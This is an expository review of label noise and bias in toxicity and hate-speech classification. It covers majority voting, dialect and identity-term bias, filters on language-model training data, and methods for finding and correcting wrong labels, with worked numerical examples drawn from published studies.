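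### What a majority vote discards

Suppose 30% of readers find a post toxic. The majority of three randomly chosen annotators will label it toxic 22% of the time, and the majority of five 16% of the time. Two datasets can therefore have opposite gold labels for the same post without anyone making a mistake, and neither label shows what share of readers find the post toxic.

Under majority voting, a small group can also rarely decide a label on its own. African Americans made up 13.4% of the US population when Goyal and colleagues recruited their annotators. If five annotators were drawn at random from that population for each post, about half of all posts would have no African American annotator, and only 2% would have an African American majority.

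A model that predicts each annotator's labels keeps this information. It typically has a shared part that processes the text and a separate output for each annotator. During training, a post affects only the outputs for the people who labelled it. Given a new post, the model predicts how each annotator would label it, and the user decides how to combine the predictions. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which such models predicted even the single combined label better than models trained on that label alone.

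Because the votes are combined at the end, the user can change who gets a vote. *Jury learning*, which Röttger and colleagues also describe, predicts the verdict of a jury whose make-up the user chooses. If 90% of a targeted group and 20% of everyone else find a post toxic, and the targeted group makes up 13.4% of annotators, then 29% of all annotators find it toxic and the majority label is "harmless". On a jury with half its members from the targeted group, 55% would find it toxic and the majority label would be "toxic", even though no individual opinion has changed. Choosing the jury means deciding whose judgement should count, which can't be settled by collecting more data.

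These models need many labels from each annotator, and they learn an annotator's careless habits as well as their real opinions. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses annotators' backgrounds to predict their labels on two datasets with about four and six annotators per text. It excludes annotators with fewer than 20 labels and counts every rating above zero as toxic or hateful, so the data still show who disagreed but not how strongly.

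### African American English

Some labelling errors recur across many annotators and affect the same people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two popular Twitter datasets: Founta and colleagues' tweets, and 24,783 tweets that Thomas Davidson and others had found using terms from Hatebase, an online database of hate speech. The table shows how often the classifiers wrongly called a tweet offensive (Hatebase) or abusive (Founta). African American English is a family of dialects common among, but not limited to, African Americans, and "white-aligned" tweets use vocabulary more typical of white Americans.

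| Training data | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Hatebase tweets | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta tweets | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Accuracy did not reveal this. On the Hatebase tweets, the classifier correctly labelled 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. Annotators had labelled over three quarters of that dataset offensive, and tweets in African American English especially often, so mistakes on the few harmless ones barely affected accuracy.

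Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five datasets and ran them on separate tweets, 1.1 million by users whose language was mostly typical of Black Americans and 14.5 million by users whose language was mostly typical of white Americans. The figures are the shares of tweets that each classifier flagged.

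| Training data | Class | Black-aligned | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem, activist annotators | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Hatebase tweets | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck and others | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

Using expert annotators didn't remove the gap. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled the tweets in the second row, and the classifier trained on those labels still flagged black-aligned tweets almost twice as often.

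These millions of tweets were unlabelled, so a higher rate does not by itself prove error. The two groups may differ in how often they use words that the datasets count as offensive. One reclaimed slur appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore also compared only tweets containing that word. The gap for Founta's "abusive" class narrowed to 8.6% against 6.7%, mainly because the classifier labelled over 90% of these tweets "hateful" in both groups. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, it labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets hateful and 2.7% of white-aligned ones. Differences in vocabulary therefore explain only part of the disparity.

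How much of the rest is labelling error again depends on how "offensive" is defined. If it covers any swear word, many of these labels are correct, but the definition itself affects one dialect more than others. If it means an attack on somebody, those labels are wrong.

### Telling annotators about dialect

Annotators usually see only the text, not who wrote it or to whom. Sap and colleagues tested whether more information would change annotators' labels. They collected five ratings each for 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different annotators in each. The table shows how often annotators answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

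| Information given | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect of the tweet | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Adding a sentence or two of context reduced the "offensive to anyone" labels by more than a fifth, which is a lot for such a small change. Annotators may have understood the tweets better, or they may have avoided the label so as not to seem prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and there were no independent labels to check their answers against.

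Both 2019 studies identified African American English with a model that Su Lin Blodgett and others had built by matching the locations of 59 million tweets with census data and learning which words were typical of neighbourhoods with different populations. The model estimates how much of a tweet's language resembles each group's. Its estimates for African American English had a correlation of only 0.21 with tweeters' self-reported race. Many African Americans don't write in the dialect, at least on Twitter, and some people who do aren't African American.

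Using a dialect detector also risks circularity. If the detector recognises the dialect partly by words that also count as offensive, it will select tweets with more of those words than the dialect generally contains. A second comparison by Sap and colleagues suggests that this affects the results. Their classifiers labelled tweets in the detected dialect offensive or abusive more than twice as often as white-aligned tweets. When the researchers compared authors by self-reported race instead, the ratio was about 1.5, which is still a substantial disparity and doesn't depend on the detector.

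### Words for identities

Classifiers also misjudge texts that mention particular groups, and this can happen even when every training label is correct. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, investigated why an early Jigsaw classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. In its training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. If about 9.6% of the comments were toxic, as in the test set, then roughly 58% of comments containing the word were toxic. People often used it as an insult, so the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

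Dixon and colleagues' remedy was to add harmless examples of the affected words. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, enough to make the words no more common in toxic texts than in others of similar length. They didn't label the passages, but a check of 1,000 found 99.5% harmless. To measure the effect, they inserted 51 identity terms into template sentences such as "I am a ... person, ask me anything" and added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate. The total fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages instead raised it by 5%, so the choice of examples mattered, not just the amount of data. AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

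That is a good result for a few thousand unlabelled passages, but most of the variation between terms remained. The method also requires somebody to know which words are affected, as does Wiegand and colleagues' suggestion of adding harmless football tweets. Both would help less with dialect. A team can find thousands of encyclopedia passages that mention gay people, but very few in African American English. If annotators have mislabelled the dialect, more examples from the same annotators will contain the same mistakes.

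### Why debiasing the model has limits

Relabelling is expensive, so researchers have tried to remove the bias during training. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested two kinds of method. The first drops training examples that are too easy, on the theory that a model gets these right by relying on shortcuts such as swear words. The second trains the classifier alongside a simple model given only the suspect words, so that the classifier gains little from learning what those words already predict.

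Both had limited success with swear words, identity terms and dialect, probably partly because they treat the labels as correct. If annotators have marked a friendly tweet as abusive, a method can give the tweet less weight, but it can't supply the right label. Swear words are also hard to correct for because they are more common in abuse, so a classifier that ignored them would lose useful evidence.

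Zhou and colleagues then tried correcting the labels automatically. They had GPT-3 rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English, and gave each original tweet the label a classifier assigned to the rewritten version. This weakened the link between dialect and toxicity, and they concluded that relabelling biased data works better than debiasing a model trained on it. They present the method as a proof of concept. Rewriting can turn a reclaimed slur into a harmless word, which is appropriate when friends are greeting each other but would also remove the offence from a real insult.

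### How automatic labels enlarge the problem

A biased classifier does more damage as a labeller than as a moderator's assistant, because its mistakes become the next classifier's training data. Suppose a classifier labels a million white-aligned tweets and 100,000 in African American English, with 3% toxic in each group. It finds 80% of the toxic tweets in both groups and has the same false positive rates as the classifier Sap and colleagues trained on the Founta dataset. It would mark 6.8% of the white-aligned tweets as toxic and 27.6% of those in African American English. Tweets in African American English would make up 9% of the total but 37% of the false positives, and the next classifier would train on data in which they were labelled toxic four times as often as white-aligned tweets.

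Hard labels can widen the gap further. If annotators marked 60% of the seed tweets containing a certain dialect expression as offensive, a classifier with no other information about these tweets would score each of them 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would label every new tweet containing the expression toxic, raising the share from 60% to 100% in one round. Soft labels would preserve the 60%. A confidence filter that drops tweets scored between 0.2 and 0.8 would remove all the tweets with the expression, including the harmless ones that could have corrected the classifier.

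This is feature-dependent noise. Nanda and colleagues' machine-made labels contained a version of it, a bias against identity groups, and Perspective's labels have a similar problem. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and an equivalent sentence in African American English a score of 95%. Perspective's scores may also under-represent the same groups' opinions more generally. In the 2021 study, its scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call the comparison a pilot.

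A held-out test set won't reveal these errors if the same kind of annotators labelled it. The team needs to measure each group's false positive rate against labels from people who know the dialect. A random sample contains few posts in a less common dialect, so the team has to search for more, which brings back the problem of recognising the dialect from text.

### Filters for language-model training data

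The same errors affect what language models learn to write. The best-known early case is C4, a large collection of web pages from which Google removed every page containing a word on a public list of obscene terms. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. At these rates, if African American English made up 1% of the pages before filtering, it would make up about 0.6% afterward. The estimates are less certain for web pages because they rely on Blodgett's dialect model, which was built for tweets, but a sevenfold difference is hard to attribute to the model's errors alone.

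The list was also unusually likely to remove pages that mention sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read samples of the removed pages and found that 36% of those with the word "gay" and 22% of those with "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the removals were therefore defensible given the list's purpose.

Replacing the word list with a classifier doesn't solve this. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) used Perspective's scores to filter training data. The resulting models wrote less toxic text but became worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compared filtering methods from the technical reports of 55 language models and found the same trade-off, with filters reducing harmful content but leaving groups that face discrimination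 even less well represented.

Recent filters differ in how exposed they are to the problem. Apertus's filter deletes at most 5% of the documents in each language, which prevents it from deleting far more of one language than of another but doesn't protect dialects within a language. If African American English made up 1% of the English documents and scored high enough, the filter could delete all of it and stay within the 5% limit. CuratorKIT's default settings do not reassess a harmless text that received a confidently wrong score.

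Developers could check for this by comparing removal rates between dialects and between texts that mention different groups, and by having people read a sample of the rejected texts. Outsiders can run these checks only if the developers publish the rejected texts or describe the filter precisely enough to reproduce it, and the largest developers do neither.

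## Finding wrong labels and training in spite of them

A team can estimate how many of its labels are wrong by checking a random sample, but this doesn't show which of the other labels are wrong, and rereading a million posts to find out is impractical. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to pick out suspicious labels, and for training methods that are less affected by the wrong labels that remain.

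### Counting suspicious labels

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, proposed a method that needs only the dataset's labels and a classifier's scores:

1. Split the dataset into four parts. Train a classifier on three and score the fourth, then rotate until every post has a score from a classifier that didn't train on it. Otherwise, the classifier might simply have memorised the label in question.
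2. Calculate a threshold for each class. For "toxic", it is the average toxic probability of the posts labelled toxic, and for "harmless", the average harmless probability of the posts labelled harmless.
3. Count a post as probably toxic if its toxic probability reaches the toxic threshold, and as probably harmless if its harmless probability reaches the harmless threshold. If it reaches both, use the more probable class. If it reaches neither, leave it out.
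4. Scale the counts up to the full number of posts with each label.
5. Remove the posts whose label and probable class differ, and train on the rest.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them labelled toxic, and the thresholds are 0.46 for toxic and 0.94 for harmless. The third step might give these counts:

| Label | Probably toxic | Probably harmless | Neither | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
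| Toxic | 480 | 120 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 140 | 6,860 | 2,000 | 9,000 |

Among the 600 posts labelled toxic that reached a threshold, 120 (20%) look mislabelled, which suggests 200 wrong labels in the whole row. In the second row, which holds the posts labelled harmless, 140 of 7,000 (2%) look mislabelled, which suggests 180. The dataset would then have about 380 wrong labels and 980 truly toxic posts. By these estimates, the labeller missed 18% of the toxic posts and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless ones.

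The separate thresholds matter because classifiers often give a rare class low scores. A post labelled harmless with a toxic probability of 0.48 counts as suspicious here, but a cut-off at 0.5 would miss it.

By default, the method removes the 260 posts in the two suspicious cells. To make up for the missing posts, it gives the remaining ones more weight in training, about 1.23 for toxic posts (980 / 800) and 1.02 for harmless ones.

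Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method can find all the wrong labels and no others, even if the classifier's probabilities are somewhat off. But the proof assumes class-conditional noise, in which the chance of a wrong label doesn't depend on the text, and most of their experiments used images. Labeling with a word list breaks that assumption, and a classifier that has learned to miss implicit insults won't flag their wrong labels.

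Cleaning can make such a dataset worse. Suppose it contains 100 similar polite stereotypes, 97 labelled harmless and three correctly labelled toxic. A classifier that learns these proportions gives each one a 0.97 probability of being harmless, which is above the threshold, so the method removes the three correct labels. Having people read the flagged posts is safer than deleting them automatically.

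### Tracing a mistake back to training posts

*Influence methods* trace a known mistake back to the training posts that caused it. Han and Tsvetkov (2020) used these methods in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity* to find offensive posts that Perspective scored as harmless.

Perspective's own training data weren't available, so the researchers trained a BERT "student" to imitate it on 12,000 posts from SBIC: 8,000 harmless posts, 2,000 openly offensive ones and 2,000 veiled offences that Perspective had wrongly labelled harmless. The student learned the same mistake, recognising 97.2% of open offences in a test set but only 1.2% of veiled ones.

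Han and Tsvetkov then took another 100 veiled offences as probes and asked which training posts had pushed the student towards calling them harmless. Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, and each step lowers the loss on the posts the model is learning from. The *gradient* of a loss lists how much it changes with each parameter. For a step of size η on one training post:

change in the probe's loss ≈ −η × (gradient of the training post's loss · gradient of the probe's loss)

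The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The probe's loss uses the *wrong* label, so the mistake becomes more likely when this loss falls.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the probe's gradient is (1, 3). A training post with the gradient (2, 1) gives a dot product of 5, so learning from it made the mistake more likely. A post with the gradient (−3, 0) gives −3, so learning from it made the mistake less likely. The *gradient product* method adds up these products over copies of the model saved after each pass through the data.

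The researchers compared it with three alternatives. *Influence functions* estimate how the trained model would change if one post counted slightly more, using approximations that require a lot of computation. The *embedding product* finds training posts that the model represents similarly to the probe. The simplest alternative ranks posts by their training loss, without using probes.

| Ranking method | Veiled offences in the top 500 | In the top 2,000 | Recall after correcting the top 2,000 | Recall after flipping the top 2,000 |
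|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 100 | 400 | not tested | not tested |
| Embedding product | 162 | 570 | 16.9% | 29.9% |
| Training loss | 267 | 775 | 26.7% | 41.5% |
| Influence functions | 259 | 806 | 28.0% | 41.7% |
| Gradient product | 290 | 961 | 37.5% | 51.1% |

Recall here is the share of veiled offences in the test set that the retrained student detected. It would have been 76.0% if every training label had been correct. The gradient product was clearly the best method, but ranking by loss is much simpler than influence functions and did almost as well.

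"Correcting" means somebody checks each of the 2,000 posts and changes only the wrong labels. The researchers simulated this with SBIC's existing labels. "Flipping" changes all 2,000 labels to "offensive" without a check. It gives higher recall, but more than half of the flipped posts were harmless, and the share of harmless test posts flagged by the student rose to 12.4%, compared with 2.4% after correcting. In a stream of 99,000 harmless posts and 1,000 veiled offences, flipping would find 136 more offences than correcting but raise about 9,900 more false alarms.

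The search was also easier than it would be in practice, because a fifth of the posts labelled harmless were veiled offences. These would be much rarer in an ordinary dataset, so a list of 2,000 suspicious posts would contain far fewer. However, the methods still beat random selection by a similar margin with only 20 probes.

### Relabelling older datasets for implicit hate

*Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* applies a similar idea to four existing datasets. Two experts and the language model GPT-4o wrote a trusted set of 500 examples, half of them harmful. The researchers trained BERT on each dataset and tested it on the trusted set. For each mistake, they found the 10 or 20 most similar training posts whose label matched BERT's wrong answer. They tried dropping those posts, having GPT-4o relabel them, or relabelling them and adding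 paraphrases that expressed the same hatred implicitly.

The 12.9-point F1 improvement that the paper reports is the largest of many results. Overall, the three remedies performed about equally well. Each raised the published score by about 4.5 points on average across four training sets and three tests of implicit hate, but lowered scores on the other general datasets by an average of 2 to 2.5 points.

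The largest gain was on the Waseem tweets, after the researchers dropped 8,343 of the 16,907 tweets over 16 rounds. Removing about half of a dataset goes beyond correcting occasional errors. The researchers also picked the best round by hand, which may exaggerate the gains.

The F1 scores look odd. Before cleaning, the classifier trained on the Waseem tweets found 6.4% of the implicit hate in one test set. The tests used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so F1 averaged over the two classes could be at most 0.40, but the published figure is 0.512. The scores look more like accuracy. If so, guessing would score 0.5, and the 12.9-point gain, from 0.355 to 0.484, would still leave the classifier slightly worse than guessing.

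The problem lies partly in the tests, which count explicit hate as negative and so penalise a general classifier for flagging it. The researchers therefore prefer recall. It rose from 6.4% to 64% on the first of these tests, but it also rises when a classifier flags more of everything.

Scores were higher in 11 of 12 comparisons when GPT-4o relabelled both the training and test posts than when it relabelled only the training posts. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o's labels are better, since a classifier trained on them should agree with GPT-4o on the test posts.

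### An audit of one classifier's errors

Label audits can change how accurate a classifier appears. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to focus on the words that annotators had marked as their reasons. On HateXplain, which sorts posts into hate speech, offensive and normal, the classifier's predictions differed from 597 of 1,922 test labels. Two researchers read those 597 posts and judged that 335 (56%) had problematic labels. Some posts labeled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and some labeled "hate speech" had no clear target.

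Without the 335 posts, the classifier's macro-F1 rose from 0.682 to 0.796. But this kind of review can only raise the score, because it removes only posts the classifier got "wrong". Nobody reviewed the other 1,325 posts, where the classifier and the label agreed but both could be mistaken. Any other classifier's score would also rise if its doubtful errors were removed. Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge that the new score isn't comparable with other classifiers' scores on the full test set, and that some of the 335 cases may be legitimate disagreements.

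A fairer audit would mix posts where the classifier disagreed with the label and posts where it agreed, and would hide the classifier's answers from the reviewers. Suppose reviewers read 100 posts from each group and found 56 wrong labels among the disagreements and 10 among the agreements. The estimate for the whole test set would be 0.56 × 597 + 0.10 × 1,325, or about 467 wrong labels. More than a quarter of those would be among the agreements, which Eilertsen and colleagues didn't review.

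Such errors also occur outside hate speech datasets. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites research that found that an average of 3.4% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten popular datasets. Correcting them changed which models ranked highest.

A label can also be right but incomplete. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, had ten experts label 15,063 validation and test texts with every category that applied, out of 15. This produced 24,034 labels. A dataset with one label per text would omit at least 37% of these, and a classifier that correctly predicted a second category would be penalized.

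Language models can do the first pass of an audit. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) uses them to detect label errors in language datasets. It notes that a model would probably be worse at finding errors in a dataset it was trained on, presumably because it would tend to repeat the published labels.

### Automatic correction

Some methods replace suspicious labels without human review. In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on labels made by software, including some from a language model and some from rules that a language model had written. Their two text datasets contain news articles sorted into four topics and questions sorted into ten, and neither covers toxicity.

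Zhaowei Zhu and others developed Docta in 2023 to audit datasets for training harmless language models. It compares each label with the labels of similar texts and takes a vote. SiDyP also starts from the labels of similar texts, then refines them with a second model. SELC uses a network's predictions from early in training, before the network memorises wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues' own method, Canola, estimates which classes the labeller confuses, trains a model that allows for this confusion, and gradually shifts each label towards the model's prediction.

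The table shows the percentage of wrong labels before and after correction.

| Texts and labeller | Before | Docta | SELC | SiDyP | Canola |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, language model | 19.0 | 22.1 | 19.0 | 29.9 | 16.3 |
| News, rules | 44.1 | 33.6 | 34.5 | 29.8 | 16.4 |
| Questions, language model | 40.0 | 48.4 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 35.9 |
| Questions, rules | 78.3 | 73.9 | 77.9 | 72.8 | 68.0 |

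All four methods improved the labels from rules, but only Canola improved the language model's labels, and not by much. This is probably because a language model gives similar texts the same wrong label, so the mistake matches the labels of the text's neighbours. Toxicity datasets labelled by language models probably have the same problem, since those models make consistent errors about subjects such as border control.

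### Building the errors into the loss

A team can also leave the labels alone and change how the classifier learns from them. *Loss correction* assumes that the team knows the labeller's error rates, *a* for toxic posts and *b* for harmless ones. It takes the classifier's estimate *p* that a post is really toxic and converts it with the noisy-probability formula from earlier:

*q* = (1 − *a*) × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*)

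It then calculates the loss from *q* instead of *p*:

loss = −log *q* if the label is "toxic", and −log(1 − *q*) if it is "harmless"

During training, the team therefore uses the labeller's error rates to convert the classifier's output, *p*, into a prediction of the noisy label. The classifier is trained to make that prediction match the noisy labels, so *p* itself can remain an estimate of the true label. After training, the team uses *p* without the conversion.

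The error rates can come from a count table like the one above or from a trusted set that the weak labeller has also labelled. Nanda and colleagues used a trusted set of news comments. They checked the weak labels on comments that every human annotator had called non-toxic and on comments that at least 90% of annotators had called toxic. This gave *b* = 5% and *a* = 40%, though they considered the estimate of *a* rough because few comments were so clearly toxic.

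With those rates, *q* is 0.55 × *p* + 0.05. If the classifier gives a comment a probability of 0.001 and the noisy label is "toxic", the ordinary loss is 6.9 and the corrected loss is 3.0, so the penalty for contradicting a label that might be wrong is smaller. Nanda and colleagues noticed that, because most comments are non-toxic, the smaller penalty pushed the classifier's scores towards zero, which changed what a given score meant.

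Loss correction has the same weakness as confident learning. For the word-based labeller that missed 40% of toxic posts, all of them implicit, the formula becomes *q* = 0.6 × *p*. The classifier still learns from the labels that *q* is 0 for implicit insults, so its estimate of *p* is 0 as well.

### Clean and noisy comments together

Nanda and colleagues tested several ways to combine 46,232 human labels, which they called clean, with 878,620 machine-made labels, which they called noisy. Each noisy label was the average of the scores from nine BERT classifiers trained on other comments from the same collection.

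The two simplest methods were to train only on comments with clean labels, and to train on all the comments while ignoring where their labels came from. A third gave the classifier an extra input that identified the kind of label. A fourth used two output layers, or *heads*, on a shared BERT model. One head learned from clean labels and the other from noisy ones, so that the noisy labels could improve the shared model without directly training the clean head. The fifth method was loss correction.

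At first, only the two-headed model stood out, with an AUC of 94.7%. Training on clean comments alone, on the plain mixture or with the extra input gave AUCs of 94.2 to 94.3%. But the two-headed model was harder to train. Only one comment in 20 was clean, so a batch of four had an 81% chance of containing nothing for the clean head to learn from, and a batch of 16 had a 44% chance. Training was very unstable with the smaller batches.

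The researchers then took every classifier trained on noisy labels and fine-tuned it on only the clean comments, at a much lower learning rate. All of them scored between 94.86% and 94.94%, including the one trained on the plain mixture, so the special methods made almost no difference after this fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning therefore gained about 0.7 points over clean labels alone. The share of toxic-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from about 5.8% to 5.1%, a drop of roughly an eighth. This is a modest but useful gain from labels that required no further human work.

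Real teams may gain less from noisy labels. The nine classifiers had learned from 220,000 human-labelled comments, almost five times the 46,232 in the clean set, so their labels carried information that the clean set lacked. Weak labels add less when a team trains its labeller on the same small set it later uses for fine-tuning.

The study also measured bias towards 13 identity groups. Two of the three measures were AUCs on selected comments, and the fine-tuned classifiers did best on both. But these measures tend to rise with overall AUC, so the result may be due more to better classification than to lower bias.

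The third measure is how often a random harmless comment that mentions a group gets a higher toxicity score than a random harmless comment that doesn't. An unbiased classifier would give 50%, but all the classifiers gave between 67.7% and 68.2%. In an earlier draft by Nanda and colleagues, the classifier trained only on clean comments had the lowest figure and the one with the extra input had the highest. Every method that used the noisy labels slightly increased this bias, and fine-tuning didn't remove the increase.

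The increase was at most half a point, but the classifier trained only on human labels was already 17.7 points above the unbiased value. Most of the bias came from something other than the noisy labels, such as the human labels or the choice of comments. The researchers also warn against generalising from one model, one dataset and machine-made errors.

### "Weaker Than You Think" and its baseline

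Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about special training methods, with harsher implications for weak supervision. They tested five ways of training on weak labels, using eight datasets for tasks such as sorting news by topic and finding names. The more elaborate methods reweighted each example, corrected its label with a second model, or used self-training.

The methods depended on clean labels to choose settings and decide when to stop, and choosing settings with weak labels was no better than picking them at random. Using more than about 30 clean examples per class brought little further improvement. However, training directly on the clean examples usually worked better.

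The researchers then gave the weakly supervised methods the same advantage by training each one on weak labels first and clean ones second, much as Nanda and colleagues had done. Even with only five clean examples per class, the elaborate methods could hardly beat ordinary training on the weak labels followed by the clean ones. With 50 clean examples per class (or 500 sentences for finding names), starting with weak labels instead of using only clean ones improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

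Zhu and colleagues also tested which clean examples helped most by varying how often the clean labels agreed with the weak labels for the same texts. Results were best at around 50% agreement and dropped substantially above 70%. Clean examples that contradict the weak labels can correct what the classifier has learned, but those that agree may reinforce a wrong rule. If a weak labeller is wrong on 4% of posts, a random clean sample will agree with it about 96% of the time, far above the best rate.

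These experiments covered English tasks with strong pretrained models and fairly simple labelling rules. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that weak labels may be more valuable in languages without such models, and they didn't test labels from large language models. GPT-5.2's labels were useful in Hakimi and colleagues' study, which is some evidence that better labellers have made weak supervision more competitive.

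Zhang and colleagues found that their harder tasks were more favourable to weak supervision than older tasks. They point out that the older tasks mostly had few classes of similar size and needed only general knowledge. Xu and colleagues found that weak labels did harm once there were enough gold ones. They recommend that anyone testing a classifier on weak labels also report the labeller's accuracy and whether the number of gold labels is above or below the point where gold labels alone do better. Otherwise, a poor result may reflect the labeller more than the classifier.

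### Where to spend a few hundred trusted labels

Suppose the team with the 10,000 posts in the count table can pay for 500 careful labels. It could reserve 200 of the labeled posts only for testing. These posts should come from every range of scores, with known chances of selection, so that the team can weight the results. If 100 of them were toxic, the estimate of recall would be accurate to within about ten points at best. That is enough to notice that a classifier misses most implicit abuse, but not to choose between two classifiers whose recall differs by one point.

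The team could check another 260 posts, all from the two suspicious cells. If half of them were mislabeled, which is roughly the success rate of Han and Tsvetkov's gradient method, the team would find 130 wrong labels, compared with about ten expected in a random sample of the same size. Checking these posts would also bring agreement between the trusted and weak labels close to the 50% that worked best for Zhu and colleagues.

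If the weak labels miss polite stereotypes, those 260 are unlikely to include any. The team could therefore use the last 40 labels for known implicit insults, collected from user reports or from people in the targeted groups. It can then search for similar posts labeled "harmless" and have people check them when there is money for more labels.

The simplest approach with good evidence is to train on the weak labels first and then, in small steps, on the trusted ones. The team need not set aside many trusted labels for deciding when to stop, since Zhu and colleagues got good results with a fixed number of steps. But Nanda and colleagues' classifier overfit quickly when it trained only on clean comments, so a long final phase is risky. The reverse order is also worth trying, since it worked better for SOLID's rarest categories. Finally, the team should train one classifier on the 300 trusted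 labels alone. If it does about as well on the test posts, the weak labels have added little.
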